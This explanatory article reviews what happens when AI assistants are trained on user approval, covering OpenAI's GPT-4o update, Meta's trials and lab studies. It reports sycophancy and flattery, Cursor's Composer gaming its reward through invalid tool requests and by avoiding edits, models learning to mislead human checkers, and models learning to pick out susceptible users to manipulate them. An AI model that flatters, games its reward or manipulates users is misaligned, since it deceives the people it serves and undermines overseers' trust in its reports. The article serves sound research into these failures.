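Even when voters compare answers, they can see at a glance which is longer, warmer or better laid out but may need an hour to find out which is correct. Han and colleagues read the responses that had earned hearts at Meta and found mostly a positive or encouraging tone, friendly endings, and factual answers that seemed correct to the user. Voters on Arena may have similar tastes, but the records that Chen and colleagues used contain no prompts or answers, so they can't be used to measure how much style contributes to the rankings.

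Companies also have a strong incentive to rank highly on Arena's leaderboard. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. A company can raise its position without training a model on votes if Arena lets it test several versions privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena had allowed a small group of companies to do this, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

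Publishing the best of several results inflates the score because each result depends partly on luck. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, excluding ties, and is about four times the gap between the first- and seventh-ranked models in November 2026.

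## What happened when companies trained assistants on user approval

Ratings of a finished assistant can't show how training it to earn higher ratings will change it. OpenAI and Meta have both trained assistants this way in products with millions of users, and have published accounts of the results. Users rated the resulting assistants more highly, but both companies had to deal with behaviour they hadn't intended.

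### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that it flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists more worrying behaviour, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

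OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. Other changes included fresher data and a new way of using memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in making the model sycophantic once they were combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

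Adding a new reward signal can reduce the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one doesn't change. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the main reward, but 1 point higher on predicted thumbs-up. If the developer adds the two rewards together and gives the thumbs-up reward a weight of 0.1, the frank reply still scores 0.1 points higher overall. At a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher. OpenAI's accounts don't include the weights it used.

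They also leave some doubt about how much the thumbs signal mattered. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from the days after the rollback, blames excessive focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report more definitely that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. None of these accounts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much difference the signal made.

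The version that OpenAI restored was also rather sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored March version. The signal added in April therefore can't explain all of the sycophancy. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them as a reward for the first time. But in its shorter explanation, the company describes them as a normal part of teaching its models, so it may have used them before in some other way.

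### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's responses to fixed sets of prompts. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, which the company's own rules discouraged.

The A/B tests looked good too. They recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and how much people used each version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

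Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model in conversation, said that this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the testing. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

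The A/B test probably measured users' reactions correctly. Approval and daily use rose together, so a researcher studying whether approval predicts retention would have counted the update as a success. But the test was a poor check on the training because both used thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people will also do well in a test that counts thumbs-up.

The complaints after the release came from OpenAI's most vocal users. They don't show that the average user disliked the new version, and most people may have gone on enjoying it. By withdrawing it, OpenAI judged that flattery can be bad for people who like it.

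Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized, and three died. These cases are a good reason to take sycophancy seriously, but they are not evidence about the thumbs signal in particular. The April update was in use for only a few days, and disturbing conversations began before it and continued through the summer.

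### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It would give expert testers' impressions more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let volunteers try some models early. It had earlier said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

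Some later safeguards measure possible harm directly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* describes new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also reported early measurements from live conversations, which can show changes in how people use a model. Unlike A/B tests that count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, these checks don't depend on whether the user was pleased.

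OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

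### Meta's trial with hearts

Meta's experiment gives better evidence of what an approval signal does, because the company trained three versions of its chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the versions, and collected at least a million prompts for each:

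| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. The 28% increase is very unlikely to be chance, since its 95% confidence interval is about 187 to 374 extra hearts per million prompts.

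The reward model had predicted increases of about 18% and 33%, both within the margins of error, so it still predicted hearts reasonably well after Meta had trained assistants to raise its score. The training worked as Meta intended, and the problem was what people give hearts for.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a reward model with an arbitrary zero point. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts it into a preference rate. A fall of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 52% of the time, and a fall of 0.25 implies about 56%. Both falls are small, but they happened while the training was still rewarding helpfulness at its full weight.

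The safety results are less clear. Both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules slightly more often than the original and wrongly refused slightly fewer requests, but the differences have no published margins of error. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is somewhat more favorable than the results justify.

### Saying goodbye too often

Oddly, the trained assistant kept ending conversations. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice to chat. Another typed gibberish several times, and the version with the higher weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

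Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in Meta's training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. Training on these hearts taught the assistant to say goodbye even when the conversation had not gone well.

The goodbyes explain very little of the rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" earn hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% rise must have come from elsewhere, probably the assistant's more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Removing every unnecessary goodbye would therefore leave most of the training's effect in place. Some of that effect may have been good for users, since a kind reply can help someone having a bad day, but the trial didn't measure that.

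Han and colleagues controlled the problem mainly by trying different weights. They preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which didn't repeat its goodbyes, although it used the word nearly three times as often as the original. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a response is helpful enough, because if a developer simply adds the rewards together, enough extra hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness.

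### What the extra hearts might mean for retention

The published results of the A/B test cover hearts but not retention. In Meta's regression on new users, a heart rate ten percentage points higher went with 1.08 times the odds of returning. The largest rise in the trial was only 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. If hearts really caused people to return, that rise would multiply the odds by:

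1.08^(0.028 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.0002

If 20% of users would otherwise return, that is about 3 extra users in every 100,000. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly two billion users for each version.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the regression compared how often individual users gave hearts, while the trial measured the rate across all messages, and the same relation may not hold for both. The true effect could also be much larger, in either direction, because training also changed responses that received no heart. For example, a friendlier tone might increase retention, while ending conversations early might reduce it. Meta could find out by measuring retention in the trial itself, but the correlation between hearts and retention gives almost no reason to expect a gain.

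### Meta's chat characters

Another team at Meta measured engagement directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and spring 2025, and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. The team measured "breadth", how regularly the average user engaged during the week, and "depth", how much people engaged if they engaged at all.

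The paper reports that seven of the eight releases increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. But the first release had slightly lower breadth than its predecessor, and only four had gains on both measures that were larger than the margin of error. New features also contributed to the gains. For example, the paper attributes the second release's 1.7% increase in breadth to letting users ask for images.

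A week is also a short test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) warns that people change how they use a model as they learn what it can do, which can produce novelty effects. Some of the extra messages may have come from people trying out a new version, and their interest may not last.

The main reward in this project came from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two responses. Nie's team considered users' own reactions too noisy to use as the main reward, but trained models to predict several of them, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

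### The failure of version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, was the one clear failure. Breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). Yet one of the checks before release had looked excellent. The team calculates a "win rate", the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's response higher than the old one's. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on prompts from users' conversations, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers' conversations.

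Nie and colleagues conclude that they had over-optimised. Training had pushed the assistant towards responses that got high but unreliable scores from the reward model.

This failure is weak evidence against training directly on users' reactions, though the team also cites it as a reason not to. The reward models behind the win rates were trained on annotators' choices, including choices about responses in users' conversations. The team had experimented with adding predicted user reactions to the reward, but doesn't report that they caused the failure. Version 12's failure is at least as much a reason to be cautious about training on annotators' approval.

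After this failure, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The results before and after give the limit only modest support:

| Version | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
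| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% and were among the most successful. The paper says the later versions kept to the limit, but version 14 did not, at least on this measure. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But a single failure is too little evidence to choose any threshold with confidence.

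### Four biases in users' reactions

Nie and colleagues had better reasons for their decision about users' reactions. They found four biases in the models that predicted them:

- Users often don't rate a clarifying question, but give a thumbs-up to the final answer. The prediction model therefore favours long answers over questions that might have led to a better one.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. Meta's other team had found the same pattern with hearts.
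- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model can predict ratings by recognising the activity without judging the response.
- The prediction model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest response.

Longer answers and warmer endings are the more dangerous in training because an assistant can easily write them. Meta trained these models to write only the next response in a recorded conversation, so they couldn't change the activity or the user's earlier mood. An assistant that learns from live conversations has more influence. *When Both Sides Adapt* describes how a model could raise its average score by steering people towards requests it handles well, for example by offering to do an easier task next.

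Meta's team decided to use predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to choose training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several responses. The team ranks them by score, keeps the best one if it is good enough, and later trains the assistant to imitate the responses it kept. The predicted reactions are an additional score in this ranking.

This is probably safer than using them as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the assistant isn't optimized over thousands of steps for whatever raises the score. But the difference is one of degree. Meta's training on hearts also repeatedly chose the best of a few responses, and the characters team rebuilt its set of examples for every new version. A preference for flattery could still build up over several releases, though the team would have a chance to notice it between releases.

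The team also tracks whether the responses it selects are longer than those it rejects, or contain more features such as set phrases and emojis. This isn't always enough. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and began cleaning up those messages too.

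### The case for users' feedback

Annotators aren't an obviously better source of approval. They may not share users' priorities, as Han and colleagues argue, and their judgements can go out of date. In the characters project, a reward model trained on choices collected up to September 2024 correctly predicted only 50.3% of the choices from live chats in the October batch, no better than chance. Even on the September batch, it predicted only 61% correctly.

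Users' comments can be more useful than their ratings. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a response. AI models were asked to improve the response, with and without seeing the objection. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the objection and in 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

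The comparison somewhat favours the models that saw the feedback, because another AI model graded whether each new response dealt with the user's objection. Its grades also agreed only weakly with a human check on these real conversations. But the researchers found the same pattern in a cleaner test, where they knew what needed fixing because they had put errors into good answers. In that test, the large model's success rate rose from 86% to 96%, and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

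They also found that an AI judge often missed the improvement. In real conversations where only the response written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that response 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relies on AI judges might therefore wrongly conclude that users' comments are useless.

None of this supports training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model can learn what to fix from an objection such as "You left out the condition that limits which accounts to delete", but not from a thumbs-down. The researchers also excluded praise, as well as objections that reflected one person's taste, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan.

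### Training on live users in 2026

Developers still disagreed in 2026 about how far to use such data. Nie and colleagues called the effective use of users' reactions in reinforcement learning an open research question. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, was already training on them continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects users' responses to its coding model, Composer, turns them into rewards and updates the model. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after running a set of standard tests on it.

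In an A/B test, edits from a new version of Composer stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the old version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The new version was also about 10% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. Keeping an edit is probably a better sign of its value than a heart reaction, since people usually remove code that doesn't work.

Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model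 was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Meta's team had found the opposite problem, that rewarding predicted thumbs-up discouraged clarifying questions. Both companies' rewards gave a question little or no credit, whether or not it was worth asking. A full answer was the better choice at Meta because it might earn a thumbs-up, while at Cursor asking a question avoided the risk of losing points for a bad edit.

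Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. People trying to finish their work will object, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. This is a good argument when users can see the failure, as they often can with broken code. Users' objections would not have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because the people in OpenAI's A/B test liked it.

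Cursor expects users to give feedback less often as its models take on longer tasks, but to judge complete results instead of single edits. Such feedback should better reflect what users need. It would still miss faults that take longer to appear, such as a security flaw in a program that seems to work.

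## Laboratory experiments on training for approval

OpenAI and Meta published how users reacted to assistants trained on approval, but not whether those users were better off. In a laboratory, researchers can choose a task with a known right outcome, train an assistant on ratings, and measure both approval and outcomes. To get this control, they usually settle for narrow tasks and often use another AI model in place of the user.

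Training for approval can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts people's ratings, or because people give high ratings to responses that don't help them. Researchers can study the first problem without involving people.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, describes the classic experiment. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It chose the better response from each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy to improve a language model's responses, and scored the results with the gold model.

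They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains disappear. This β is unrelated to the weight on the drift penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. When d reaches 4, the gold score is back at its starting value.

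Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Training against larger proxies produced higher gold scores, which then fell more slowly. More training data for the proxies helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model only stopped the training sooner and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from that model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

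Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly in line with:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The logarithm appears because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of a larger group is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. A developer with 500 times as much data should therefore allow only about twice as much KL divergence, and can expect a gain about 40% larger.

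Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies from a different family of models. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold scores when the gold model's choices contained no random errors, and about 95% or 96% when they did. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training an assistant, so they haven't shown that the formula holds in ordinary training.

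In both experiments, the gold model represents people's ratings, not their interests. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may choose responses that only appear to be what they want, and that the experiment doesn't capture such mistakes. A reward model trained on more comparisons would reproduce these mistakes more accurately.

### Whether people prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether the ratings themselves reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's published training data, in which people had chosen the more helpful response. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features.

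Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether people chose it. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

A second test used 266 common misconceptions. It paired responses that corrected the user with persuasive responses that agreed, each picked from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, so some probably chose the agreeing response because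 it convinced them, not because it flattered them.

Three years later, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) objected that agreement isn't always sycophantic. An assistant should agree, for example, with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers had an AI model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 examples, the model's verdicts matched those of most human judges 92% of the time.

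They applied this to three sets of human choices: the Anthropic data, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. The table gives how much more often the chosen response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Claims | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
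| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate. That is a reasonable reading of the Anthropic data, and it weakens the earlier finding by Sharma's team, who did not separate warranted agreement from flattery. The conclusion fits the Arena data less well, because voters there favoured agreement most strongly when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

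Arena is also the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button, because voters write their own prompts. The Anthropic raters were paid to imagine themselves as the user. People may be better at spotting flattery when it isn't aimed at them. If so, data from paid raters would understate how much users' own ratings reward flattery.

### How training amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreement in the ratings doesn't reveal how much an assistant trained on them will change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the answer for an idealised version of training with a drift penalty:

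change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's responses that agree with a user's false claim. The term m₁ is the average of e^(score ÷ β) over those agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over the rest, and Z is the average over all responses. β is the weight on the drift penalty, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Weak optimisation increases agreement if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Strong optimisation can increase agreement even when agreeing responses score lower on average, if a few of them score very high. Suppose half of a model's responses to a false claim agree with it and the other half correct it. Every correction scores 1. The most charming tenth of the agreeing responses score 3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.3. Training with weak optimisation (β = 2) reduces agreement from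 50% to 45%, while training with strong optimisation (β = 0.5) raises it to 85%.

A developer who tried mild training first would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy. The formula may also help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got in 2023. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. The two methods differ in other ways, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

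Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the rewards that stops agreement with false claims from rising, which is a penalty on agreeing responses. In the example, the penalty would be about 0.86 points when β is 0.5. In their experiments, reward models commonly scored agreement higher than correction, and these gaps changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. The penalty separates agreement from quality only if the developer knows which users are wrong. Otherwise, it also discourages the assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

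Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for desirable values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with an AI judge that used either these rules or rules favouring the opposite value.

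For all 20 values tested, the model trained on the original rules agreed inappropriately more often. It did so 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rules and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the original and opposite rules grew steadily, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000, and might have kept growing. But the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

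Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. An assistant can therefore become more sycophantic when its developer adds a memory feature, even if the developer never trains on ratings.

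### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Besides agreeing with users' mistakes, an assistant might learn to persuade people that its own wrong answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading questions and programming problems. They trained models on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then gave people 3 minutes to check each reading answer and 10 minutes to check each programming answer.

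After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although hardly any more of the answers were correct. People approved 65% of wrong answers in one reading experiment, up from 41%, and 48% in programming, up from 30%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their incorrect programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

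These numbers are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and its reward unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but this experiment is no longer good evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

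The programming reward also only approximated human approval. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests. Passing them had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. But a model could still have learned to pass easy tests without learning anything about persuading people.

### Training on simulated users

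An earlier experiment was closer to training on thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings based on everyday uses of AI. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback.

This happened even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. The models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A tester who read 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of not seeing any susceptible users.

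OpenAI's GPT-4o update supports part of this finding, but the company described general flattery and did not report that the model treated susceptible people differently. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out susceptible people if the feedback rewards it. The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it doesn't show how many real users are susceptible, or whether their ratings are consistent enough for a model to learn from.

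*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found milder forms of misleading language in a model trained on feedback. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. People might find such language harder to notice than an outright lie, and a factual accuracy check could miss some of it.

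### Feedback given in hindsight

If people rate advice before they know how it turns out, an assistant can raise its ratings by making the raters too optimistic. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing raters the consequences before they gave their ratings.

Their main test simulated a shop where a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary training, a simulated customer talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy something, and then judged the service. In the hindsight version, a language model first simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding out that the new television lacked 8K resolution. This let the customer discover false promises that could have made them happier at the checkout. The customer then compared two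 such experiences, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these choices.

The researchers scored the outcome separately from the rating. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

When the researchers trained a Llama 2 model on immediate feedback, its average rating from simulated customers reached about 4.9 out of 5, but the average outcome was −0.71. When they trained it on hindsight feedback instead, the average outcome was 0.18, or 0.12 if the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the consequences. The simulation apparently doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence it by what it tells the customer.

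Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of a newer Llama model on 200 people, about 100 for each version. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which the researchers used to measure regret:

| Training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Outcome score | Regret |
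|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the chatbots. Yet customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if none of them had bought anything. The first rating correlated significantly with the outcome only for the chatbot trained with hindsight.

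One would expect this if training on approval had destroyed the link between approval and benefit. But the human study didn't include the original, untrained chatbot, so it can't show that the link existed before training. It also used ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance. A hundred people per chatbot is enough to compare those answers, but ten scenarios is a small sample for judging the training method.

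### How well simulated customers stand in for real ones

The shop experiment allows a rough comparison of simulated customers with real ones. Both did better with the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, so the simulation correctly predicted which method would help people more. It was much less accurate in predicting how highly people would rate the chatbots. When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback with the same algorithm, simulated customers rated theirs about 4.9 out of 5, while real people rated theirs 3.74. The two chatbots were built on different Llama models, which may explain some of the gap, but simulated customers may also be easier to please.

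An experiment with simulated users can show that a reward creates an incentive to mislead, and that a particular change to the training removes it. It can't measure how often a model would mislead real people, because the researchers decide what the simulated users notice and like. Real users may check a claim or learn to distrust the assistant.

The measured outcome also has to include what people care about. A simulation can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but when someone is deciding whether to apologise to a sister, it has no correct answer to look up and must rely on the model's guess about how she will react. If the model is too optimistic about apologies, hindsight training will reward advice to apologise even when that advice is bad. Liang and colleagues recognise that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

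Instead of using the simulation, a developer could ask real users a few weeks later how the advice worked out. But the answers would arrive slowly and, as in customer surveys, people who had left would seldom reply.

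## Trials that measured both users' approval and what happened to them

Most of the laboratory experiments used simulated users or narrow tasks. In several recent trials, researchers randomly assigned real people to different assistants or different pieces of advice, then measured both their approval and some aspect of their lives or performance, in some cases weeks later.

In all these trials, the researchers set the assistants' behaviour themselves, mostly through instructions, rather than training the assistants on users' ratings. They did this to see whether people approve of behaviour that leaves them worse off. If people do, training on their approval would tend to encourage that behaviour.

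### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Someone who asks an AI about a quarrel may enjoy being told they were right, and then be less inclined to make peace. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, participants read about a quarrel and imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed one of their own real quarrels with a version of GPT-4o. The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

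The table shows how far flattery raised or lowered people's answers, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Answer | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

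In the conversations about real quarrels, people who talked to the flattering assistant rated it about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again, but were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Participants in the imagined quarrels wrote a message to the other person, and 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. These results fit the finding that Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement.

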